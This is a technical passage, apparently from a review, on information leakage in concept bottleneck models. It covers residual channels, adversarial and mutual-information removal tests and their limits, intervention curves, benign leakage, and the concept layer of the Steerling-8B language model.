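| Plain residual | 72% | 59% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Decorrelation loss | 73% | 59% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Iterative normalisation | 68% | 59% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information | 83% | 8% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

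Before any replacement, the four models with a residual had nearly the same accuracy. All four reached 60% on CIFAR-100 and between 76% and 79% on birds.

The four models differ clearly when given random concepts. A random image belongs to the right group about one time in 20, so a model that always chose a class from the group it received would be right at most about 5% of the time. The model trained to minimise mutual information had an accuracy close to that limit, while the accuracy of the other three barely changed.

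Yet true concepts raised the plain residual model's accuracy from 60% to 72%, while random ones lowered it by only a point. This is probably because a concept slightly raises the scores of the five classes in its group. The true group always contains the right class, so the increase can put that class ahead of a close competitor. A random group rarely contains a close competitor, so raising its scores does little harm. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that better accuracy after correct edits is not enough to show that the residual is free of concept information.

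Minimising mutual information did not remove all leakage through the residual. The bird concepts in this test determine the species, so the residual can add no further information about it. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 44% when it received another bird's residual, and it still identified 19% of birds correctly when given random concepts.

CIFAR-100 is also a favorable case. The residual only needs to carry a number from 1 to 5 for the position of the class within its group, which is independent of the group and supplies exactly the missing information. Results were worse with the original, noisy bird annotations. Minimising mutual information there lowered ordinary accuracy from 76% to 73%, because it forced the model to use poor concepts. The model still reached 54% with random concepts.

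The researchers also compared how well the two statistics predict a model's accuracy after correct edits. On CIFAR-100, with residuals of 8 to 32 activations, mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in this accuracy, while correlation explained at most 13%. On the bird dataset, neither statistic was consistently better.

Later work applies similar penalties elsewhere. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises task leakage inside the concept scores. It estimates the distribution of these scores by placing a small bell curve on each example, which keeps the estimate smooth enough for training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained with an independence loss.

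### How an exact copy can pass a linear test

Suppose the unlabelled channel stores a concept bit b as two signs, u₁ and u₂. The sign u₁ is +1 or −1 at random, and u₂ equals u₁ when b is 0 and −u₁ when b is 1. The product u₁u₂ then determines b, since it is +1 when b is 0 and −1 when b is 1.

A linear adversary computes w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + a and converts the total into a probability. For each value of b there are two equally likely pairs of signs, and one is the negative of the other. Any weights that push the adversary towards the right answer on one pair push it equally far towards the wrong answer on the other. The second push raises the cross-entropy more than the first lowers it, so the best weights are zero. The adversary therefore outputs 50/50, which is what L_e rewards, even though b can be recovered exactly from the channel.

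The output can still reveal the copy without any complicated machinery. Let four tokens have the logits

- A₁ = 3(u₁ + u₂) and A₂ = −3(u₁ + u₂);
- B₁ = 3(u₁ − u₂) and B₂ = −3(u₁ − u₂).

| u₁ | u₂ | b | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Each logit averages zero whether b is 0 or 1, so none of them is correlated with b. But an A token has the highest logit whenever b is 0, and a B token whenever b is 1. If the model samples from the softmax probabilities, the chance that the token comes from the pair matching b is

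(e⁶ + e⁻⁶) / (e⁶ + e⁻⁶ + 2) ≈ 0.995.

One token therefore carries about 0.96 bits about a concept that the adversary could not detect.

The unsupervised layer in the language model of Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues feeds a linear layer followed by a softmax, which is enough for this scheme to work. Nothing suggests that their trained model uses the scheme, but a linear adversary would not detect it if it did.

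*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves more generally that a linear output layer with a softmax over several classes can almost completely recover a concept that linear classifiers cannot find, provided the activations fall into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. The four pairs of signs are the simplest case. Earlier work had assumed that a linear output layer could not recover a concept hidden from linear classifiers.

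They measure information relative to a family of classifiers V:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X),

where each H_V is the lowest average cross-entropy that a classifier in V can reach, without X in the first term and with it in the second. For linear classifiers, the two signs carry 0 bits about b, while the identity of the winning token carries 1 bit. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for ordinary mutual information, which is 1 bit throughout, but it does not hold in general for information that only a limited family of classifiers can extract.

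Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this leak cannot happen for outputs with only two options if linear rules with a hard cut-off also fail to predict the concept. The two signs do not meet that condition, because a rule that answers "1" only when u₁ − u₂ is above 1 gets three of the four rows right.

### How removing a correlation can create a copy

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the linear adversary with a formula. It computes the smallest change to the activations, in squared distance, that gives them the same average for every value of the concept. The averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. The two signs already have equal averages, so LEACE would leave them unchanged.

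Removing a correlation can even put a copy where there was none. Suppose half the birds have black wings (c = 1). Hooked beaks (r = 1) occur in 80% of them and in 20% of the other birds. A residual that records only the beak is correlated with wing colour, so a decorrelation loss penalises it. The loss would prefer

r′ = r − 0.6c,

which averages 0.2 in both groups and is therefore uncorrelated with wing colour.

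| Beak | Black wings | Other wings |
|---|---|---|
| Hooked | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Not hooked | −0.6 | 0.0 |

All four values are different, so anyone who reads r′ knows the wing colour for certain. The original residual allowed only a guess that was right 80% of the time.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general for linear methods. If a yes-or-no attribute is associated with a yes-or-no task label, a representation that hides the attribute from linear classifiers, both in the whole population and among examples with the same label, contains no linear information about the label.

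They found such traces in practice. After they applied LEACE to four image models with 85 pairs of face attributes, every model still leaked the erased attribute among faces with the same task label. They also tested chest X-rays, where having a chest tube is closely associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Across all patients, a classifier detected tubes less well than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, so that test would not have revealed the leak.

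For a concept model, a tester should therefore look for "black wings" in r′ separately among birds with hooked beaks and birds without them, because a test on all birds together can miss the copy.

### Fresh classifiers find what the adversary missed

A nonlinear adversary can multiply two signs, so it could catch the copy in the earlier example. Such adversaries also let information through.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary with a hidden layer tried to predict the author's race from the network's representation. The race labels were inferred from location and wording, and the tweets were split evenly between two groups. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing.

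The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. This classifier reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%. Without an adversary the figure was 64.5%, so the adversarial training had removed some of the information but far from all of it.

The gap probably arises because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing to defeat it, so its low score may only mean that it has not caught up with the latest changes. The new classifier trains on a fixed encoder for as long as it needs. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because new classifiers also did well on data that the adversary had trained on but they had not.

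Some tweets were also much easier to classify than others, despite the overall accuracy of 56%. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times, and at least nine of the ten new classifiers agreed on 946 of about 10,000 tweets. They were right on 776 of those, or 82%. These tweets tended to contain rarer words. The researchers suggest that the encoder had seen such words too rarely to learn to hide the information they carry.

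Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn to classify sentiment. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties improved results in some settings and worsened them in others.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same pattern in gene activity data. Their network predicted the age of mice while a nonlinear adversary tried to identify the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates that trained the encoder against it. The adversary's error rose and levelled off, as it should when the information disappears. Yet a new logistic regression, a simple linear classifier,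 still recovered all four attributes better than chance. Since this classifier was simpler than the adversary, a lack of capacity alone cannot explain the adversary's failure.

Information-theoretic methods also leave some sensitive information in the representation. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks to recognise whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors, then tested whether a new classifier could use the representation to tell which of 365 kinds of scene the photograph showed. The classifier was right 31.0% of the time without protection, 12.6% after adversarial training and 2.3% after training with a penalty on mutual information. Always guessing the most common scene gave 1.4%. Across five datasets, the mutual-information method left less sensitive information than adversarial training on three, but reduced accuracy on the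 main task more on four.

They then strengthened the attack by training a small network to convert the adversarially trained representation into something closer to an unprotected one before classifying it. This raised accuracy on the scenes from 12.6% to 19.7%. So even a newly trained classifier shows only how much one particular attack can recover.

### Correlated features mislead the adversary

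*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a classifier trained to detect a concept may not rely on that concept alone. This happens even in the easiest possible case, where one set of activations holds only the concept and predicts it perfectly, and another holds only features for the main task. The classifier will still use the task features if they correlate with the concept on the examples nearest its decision boundary, because they let it separate those examples by a wider margin. More training time would not fix this problem.

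In their illustration, the main task is to predict a person's profession and the concept to remove is gender. Each person is a point on a plane, with profession along one axis and gender along the other, and the encoder must reduce the two numbers to one. It can keep only profession or mix in some gender. Both encoders predict profession perfectly, but the mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training favors it. For the points in the illustration, the adversarial gender classifier is right 50% of the time with either encoder, so its accuracy can't be used to detect which one still uses gender.

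Kumar and colleagues prove this for linear models on fixed representations. In their experiments on ordinary text classifiers, which do not meet those assumptions, adversarial training also failed to remove the concept fully. In one test, it made a classifier that had made almost no use of the concept start using it.

Correlation also changes the accuracy an adversary should reach. If the right answer to the main task agrees with the concept 80% of the time, any representation that is good for the task lets a classifier predict the concept with about 80% accuracy. Pushing the adversary's accuracy down to 50% would destroy task information. But 80% accuracy doesn't show that the concept is gone, because an adversary can get the same score from a representation that still contains it.

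They therefore test the model's answers on cases where the usual correlation breaks, and define

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the model / accuracy of a clean model|,

with both accuracies measured on those cases. The clean model comes from training on examples that all share one value of the concept, so it has no reason to use it. If the clean model gets 90% of the unusual cases right and the tested model 72%, the score is 0.2.

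### What a passed adversary test supports

When the adversary ends training at chance, the result shows only that this classifier, with its architecture and final weights, could not predict the concept from the channel. The channel may still contain information about the concept. Any classifier that succeeds proves that some information is there, but no number of failures sets an upper limit on how much there is.

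Fresh classifiers justify a stronger claim. If several kinds, including nonlinear ones, stay at chance on new data, both overall and among examples with the same label, then a copy in any form those classifiers can learn is unlikely to be present in most inputs. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated their language model for concept accuracy, steerability and fluency, but not for what a fresh classifier could read from its unsupervised layer.

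The qualifier "most inputs" matters because a channel that fully reveals a yes-or-no concept on 2% of inputs, and carries no information about it on the rest, allows an accuracy of only 51%. Measuring accuracy near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 test cases. Even then, an overseer who cares about rare and serious cases would need to test those cases separately.

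A failed test is also limited evidence because, as with any probe, recovering a concept does not show that the model uses it. Kumar and colleagues therefore object to treating every recovered attribute as a failure of removal. Reliance scores and interventions can test whether the model uses the concept.

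## Intervention tests and the case for tolerating some leakage

To see whether a model's answers follow its named concepts, researchers correct the concepts and check how the answers change.

### The intervention curve

Researchers take test images with known concepts and replace the model's predicted values with the true ones, a few at a time. They plot task accuracy against the number of concepts replaced to get the intervention curve. They usually choose the concepts at random and replace related ones together, such as all the wing colours.

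If accuracy rises, the predictor must be responding to the concept values, because nothing else has changed. If the concept scores did not affect the answers, the accuracy curve would be flat. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore describes the curve as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A control model, trained to put label accuracy far above concept accuracy, did not improve with corrections. Corrections also helped models with a linear predictor less than models with a non-linear one, even though both kinds had similar concept and label accuracy beforehand. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict how well corrections will work.

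A model's accuracy before any corrections matters, as well as how quickly it improves as people correct concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with hard concepts become very accurate once people have corrected most concepts, but they start out far less accurate than the paper's own models and gain much less from the first few corrections.

Two controls make a rising curve more convincing. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the score of every concept present in an image, then repeats the test with the concept labels shuffled, so the same number of scores rise but for the wrong concepts. Accuracy with shuffled labels was 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on birds, well below the accuracy with the right labels, so the improvement depended on what the concepts meant. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also enters false values, which should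 reduce accuracy only slightly if the model bypasses its concepts.

A flat curve can have causes other than a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* examines a design that replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the model never learned to recognise the concept, the two vectors are almost identical, so correcting the concept changes almost nothing.

### The case against leakage

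Critics of leakage argue that it makes interventions unpredictable. For example, the model that tells cats from dogs by comparing its fur and tail scores might give a dog 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and its predictor would answer "dog" because the fur score is lower. If a person correctly sets fur to 1, the fur score becomes higher than the tail score and the answer changes to "cat". If they also set tail to 1, the scores are equal and the predictor can only guess. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models, and they attribute this to leaked information.

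Critics also object that, with leakage, the concepts leave out part of the reason for an answer. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its tumour-grade score. A doctor reading the score can't tell that the recommendation depends on those signs. If the doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

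Contrary to their view, a poor intervention curve does not always mean that a model leaks. Besides the design with near-identical vectors, a model without leakage can do worse when a person corrects one concept but not a related one, because the predictor may never have seen that combination of concept values in training.

### Leakage poisoning

Corrections should be especially useful when image quality is poor, because an expert may still recognise features that the model misreads. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding black and white specks to photographs before correcting the concepts.

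With every concept corrected, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because its predictor received the same ones and zeros in both cases. Concept embedding models were still much less accurate on the noisy photographs. Correcting a concept in such a model selects a vector, such as the one for "black wings", but the model computes that vector from the photograph. Noise in the photograph therefore makes the vector unlike any the predictor received in training. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

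They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those concepts. Otherwise, predicting from the corrected concepts alone, without the photograph, would be more accurate.

Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds a residual computed from the photograph:

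vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) · residual,

where p is the model's probability for the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the residual. At p = 0.60, it keeps only 3%. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy photographs, so the model relies more on the fixed vectors there.

MixCEM usually met the standard on noisy images, while the other designs with a bypass did not. In the nine-concept animal task, it was up to about 48% more accurate than a concept embedding model when people corrected concepts on noisy images. Without corrections, noise still greatly reduced accuracy. On birds with 22 concepts, both models were about 74.5% accurate on clean photographs, but corrupting 5% of pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy to 29.69% and the concept embedding model's to 24.08%.

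The method depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. If the model is confident but wrong, it keeps most of the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that experts can't correct a concept they can't recognise in a degraded image.

### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led that study, argued in 2026 that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. The argument is that concept lists are normally incomplete, so banning leakage would make concept models too inaccurate for most real tasks.

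The proposal is to allow *benign leakage*. It divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains all the information about the label that the photograph has and the true concepts lack.
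- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i. The part that people can change tells the predictor as much about the label, beyond the rest of the layer, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

If the residual held a full copy of wing colour, the part that people can change would add nothing and localisation would fail.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

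L_int = average label loss with every concept set to its true value.

This favours sufficiency. With every concept correct, the lowest loss a sufficiently flexible predictor can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the loss can fall only if the residual carries more information that the concepts lack. The proof assumes that interventions change only the concept part.

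L_int does not optimise localisation directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the true wing colour always appears in the same place, so using it there should be easier than learning to re-encode it in the residual. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, setting 22 of its neurons to the true concept values when computing L_int. The network became responsive to corrections, and those neurons learned to predict their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%, where chance is 50%.

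### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free activations

The main example is the bird task with 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 free (unlabelled) activations was 73.31% accurate, while a non-leaky model without them was 47.61% accurate. Their mean concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.65% and 93.90% respectively. The leaky model, which Espinosa Zarlenga trained with L_int, also responded well to corrections, whereas the same design trained without L_int hardly responded.

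Both predictors are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their concept weights by counting, for each species, how many concepts are among the five with the largest weights in both models.

| Models compared | Average number shared, out of five |
|---|---|
| Leaky model with L_int and non-leaky model | 4.31 |
| Two non-leaky models with different random seeds | 4.45 |
| Leaky model without L_int and non-leaky model | 2.01 |

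Five activations picked at random from the leaky model's 522 would have, on average, only 0.05 activations in common with the non-leaky model's list. When Espinosa Zarlenga compared longer lists, the overlap also stayed close to the overlap between two seeds. This is good evidence that L_int made the leaky model give named concepts large weights, much as the non-leaky model does.

### What the curve and the weights miss

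These results put no upper bound on how much the free activations contribute. With several concepts corrected, the leaky model was more accurate than the non-leaky model with every concept corrected, so some of its accuracy must have come from something other than the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also takes this as a sign of leakage. Debot and Marra make the general point that a model can respond strongly to corrections even when its side channel holds a lot of information about the task.

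A correction also changes a concept value only where the model's value was inaccurate. If the model already has every concept right, corrections have little effect, and the curve doesn't show what those answers depend on.

Training with corrections can also inflate the curve. In a concept embedding model, a correct intervention selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues found that training can make the matching vector carry more information about the label than the other. Some of the improvement after a correction may come from this extra information rather than from the concept's meaning. They call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset.

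The overlap among the largest weights misses the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose a species' score depends on five concepts with a weight of 1 each and 500 free activations with a weight of 0.1 each, and every concept and free activation ranges from 0 to 1. The five largest weights all belong to concepts, but the concepts can change the score by at most 5, while the free activations can change it by up to 50. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its activation. Making a free activation ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller leaves every prediction the same but lowers that weight's rank.

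Switching off the free activations and computing the Sidechannel Independence Score would measure their contribution more directly.

Missing concepts may also explain less of the accuracy gap than the defence suggests. Marcou and colleagues built a bird task with 22 concepts by the same procedure. A linear classifier given the true concepts was 84.91% accurate, while a model that had to predict them and pass them on as hard values was 47.87% accurate. Most of the shortfall came from mistakes in predicting the concepts. Free activations can compensate for such mistakes by carrying better evidence about the same 22 concepts, but localisation is supposed to prevent this kind of duplication. Their nine-concept animal task supports the defence better, because models with a side channel were much more accurate than even the true concepts allowed.

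### Does a non-leaky model explain more?

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claim that leaky models are less interpretable, arguing that when concepts are missing, a non-leaky model also explains the label only partially and makes many more mistakes. Experts, too, often explain their own decisions only partially. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees little reason to prefer the less accurate model, and considers the claim unfalsifiable unless critics define interpretability.

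This argument is persuasive if the explanation is meant to show why a bird belongs to a species, because neither model can give the full reason without beak shape on the list. But an overseer may want to know why the model gave its answer. If a non-leaky model with hard concepts calls a crow a raven, its 22 concept values and its weights fully explain the mistake, whereas a leaky model's mistake may come from any of 500 activations that nobody can interpret. Critics can use Debot and Marra's definition of representation interpretability, which is testable because it requires predictions to depend only on variables people can read.

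The choice therefore depends on the use. A birdwatcher who wants the right name and sometimes offers a hint should prefer the leaky model. Someone who must check that a medical recommendation doesn't depend on an irrelevant feature has reason to accept lower accuracy, or to decide that the concept list isn't good enough for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make misleading shortcuts easier to learn, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to rebut the objection.

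### When people correct only some concepts

L_int trains the model for the case where every concept is correct, but people will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

For example, suppose a bird is a crow exactly when it has black wings, and half the birds do. The encoder gets wing colour wrong on 10% of photographs of each kind, and one free activation is on exactly when the encoder makes this error. The predictor reverses the wing value whenever that activation is on, so it is always right. Both conditions hold, because the true concept determines the label and the wing value supplies the full bit of information about the label once the free activation is known. If a person corrects every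 wing value, the predictor still reverses the same 10%, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

L_int would penalise this predictor for the mistakes it makes when every concept is corrected to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga had also acknowledged that conditions on the representation alone can't guarantee good interventions, which also depend on the predictor. However, L_int doesn't constrain the predictor's behaviour when only some concepts are corrected.

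To test such cases, the researchers made 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and trained models with free activations on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int training, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss instead of increasing it. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

They therefore added a second penalty:

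L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

During training, the method samples a random set of corrected concepts and one more concept to correct. The penalty can change the predictor and the free activations but not the concept scores. Adding the penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

These percentages include any rise in the loss, however small. With L_int alone, the largest rise in an order averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 rise that correcting every concept caused in models trained without either penalty. With L_mono, that largest rise averaged 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, so a correction can still make a right answer wrong on a particular photograph.

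### Letting a correction update the residual

In the designs so far, the free activations stay fixed when a person corrects a concept, so any copy of the old value in them remains. Marcou and colleagues designed Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models (October 2026) to update that copy too.

For each photograph, the model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the logits of the concepts and of the residual variables. This gives every variable a mean and every pair a covariance, which describes how the two tend to vary together. After a person has set all the concept logits to corrected values z, the residual's mean becomes

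μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c and μ_r are the original means, Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc those between the residual and the concepts. The model then draws yes-or-no values for the residual variables from the updated distribution and passes them to a linear predictor with the corrected concepts.

Suppose a concept and a residual variable both have a mean of −1, the concept has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a person corrects the concept's logit from −1 to 2, the residual's mean rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.4, which raises the corresponding probability from 27% to 80%. If the covariance were zero, the correction would not change the residual's mean.

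The researchers trained the model with L_int and 20 residual variables. On the bird task with 22 concepts, its accuracy before any corrections was 68.20%, compared with 49.03% for a similar model without a residual and 64.77% for a concept embedding model. With every concept corrected, its accuracy rose above 90%, while a linear classifier on the true concepts reached 84.91%. It also beat the concept embedding model after only a few corrections, which is more likely in practice than correcting every concept. On the full animal task, however, it was less accurate than a linear classifier on the true concepts, even with every concept corrected.

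The results don't show how much of this comes from updating the residual, because the model versions differ in training loss and number of residual variables but all update the residual. Updating is clearly not enough by itself, since corrections hardly affected accuracy in the version with 500 residual variables and no L_int. Marcou and colleagues point out one possible reason. The predicted means of a concept and a residual variable can rise and fall together across photographs, even if the model predicts almost no covariance between the two for any single photograph. The residual could then hold a copy of the concept that a correction barely changes.

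The method also needs much more computation when the residual is large. With 22 concepts, the model has to predict 903 distinct variances and covariances for each photograph if there are 20 residual variables, and 136,503 if there are 500.

Updating the residual may make corrections more effective, but it doesn't make the residual easier to interpret. A birdwatcher who corrects the wing colour also changes unnamed variables, by amounts that vary between photographs.

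## Language models trained with built-in concept variables

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has named variables for 33,732 concepts, compared with at most 14 in the language model that Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues trained with an adversary. The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and described its training that August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. All the results for the model come from Guide Labs, which also designed the metrics.

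People could not label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a classifier to label the rest of the text. A "true" concept here therefore means one that this classifier assigned. In a blind test, people rated how well concept names fitted groups of typical words. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The result is evidence that the names are good, but it doesn't show that each passage has the right labels.

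### Three parts of every logit

At each position in the text, the network produces a hidden state h, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h to a final linear layer that computes a logit for every token. Steerling-8B first splits it:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

- k̂ is the known part. The model gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results.
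- û is the unknown part. The model computes it in the same way from 101,196 further concepts that have no labels in training.
- ε = h − k̂ − û is the residual, which is whatever the other two parts leave out.

The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position. If W_y is the final layer's list of weights for token y, the token's logit is

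ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

The sum is exact because the final layer is linear. But substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h, so the final layer receives the same vector as it would without the split. If someone replaced every concept vector with a random one, the residual would change to compensate, and the model's predictions would stay the same. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the model relies on its concepts. Whether it does depends on how Guide Labs trained it.

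### The training losses

Guide Labs gives four losses equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep.

The first is the language-modelling loss, L_LM. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that learns by filling in masked tokens, and L_LM is its error on those tokens.

The concept loss has to work with labels that apply to a whole passage. It therefore estimates the probability that a concept appears at least once:

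1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n),

where k₁ to k_n are the concept's activations at the masked tokens. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply what the true concepts leave out. If k̂_true is the known part computed from the true labels, the target for û is h − k̂_true, and the loss is the squared distance from it. Guide Labs writes that the residual vanishes when û reaches this target. But in that case

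ε = h − k̂ − (h − k̂_true) = k̂_true − k̂,

which is zero only if the known part is also right. Otherwise the residual contains the known part's mistakes. If the model fails to activate "sports" in a passage about sports, the residual supplies the missing "sports" vector, and a person reading the activations sees no sign of it.

The independence loss penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts:

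L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1)).

Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts at M masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and d is the width of the hidden state. The loss is a form of the decorrelation loss that Zabounidis and colleagues tested. Guide Labs considers a linear measure sufficient because the final layer is linear, but a softmax follows that layer. In the two-sign example, the softmax let a copy that a linear measure cannot detect determine the token. The loss also depends on scale, since halving û cuts the loss to a quarter without changing any correlation.

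### Substituting the true concepts

L_LM can make the known activations leak, just as the label loss does in joint training. To limit this, Guide Labs sometimes replaces k̂ with k̂_true during training, a technique called teacher forcing. Koh and colleagues' independent training does this at every step. Guide Labs starts the same way, then lowers the share of steps to half during pretraining and to zero during a shorter second stage, mid-training, because the deployed model will have no true labels to use.

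In a smaller model, lowering the share to zero during pretraining didn't affect capability, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well. The match stalled near 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.7 when the share stayed at half. So the substitution clearly helps the vectors acquire the right meaning. It is less clear how much leakage it prevents, because this score covers the words that a concept's vector promotes, while leakage concerns what its activation encodes. The scores of Parisini, Makonnen and their colleagues would measure leakage more directly.

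### Capability at larger scales

Guide Labs trained language models that write one token after another and diffusion language models, each with and without the concept layer, at sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. In each case, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power of the training compute. Adding the concept layer changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for the token-by-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. The company concludes that the concept layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as scale increases.

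If the steeper slopes continued at larger sizes, concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, but Guide Labs attributes the slopes to a handicap in small concept models. The concept list has the same length at every model size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

The fits for concept models used training runs of up to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as many. The fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72. This doesn't show how much the concept layer affects performance, which would require a comparison with an otherwise identical 8B model without one. Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA 3 8B. These two models and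 the four others in the comparison used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and their training data differed too.

All the concept models in the scaling study kept their residual, so the final layer could still receive the whole hidden state. This makes their small loss in performance less surprising, and the result doesn't show what the loss would be without the residual.

### How the interpretability metrics scale

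Guide Labs also measured how four metrics change with scale. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a logit's size that comes from the known and unknown parts together. For the fourth, known concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens its vector promotes.

All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Increasing model size mainly improved the two losses, while adding data mainly improved alignment, so no single split of a compute budget between them is best for every metric.

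The table compares two forecasts for Steerling-8B with its values after each stage of training. Guide Labs tested the forecasts against the mid-trained model.

| Metric | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
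| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The low concept loss is hard to interpret because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. If each passage had ten concepts, giving every concept the same probability, 10/33,732, would achieve a loss of about 0.0027. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which is a better sign of performance.

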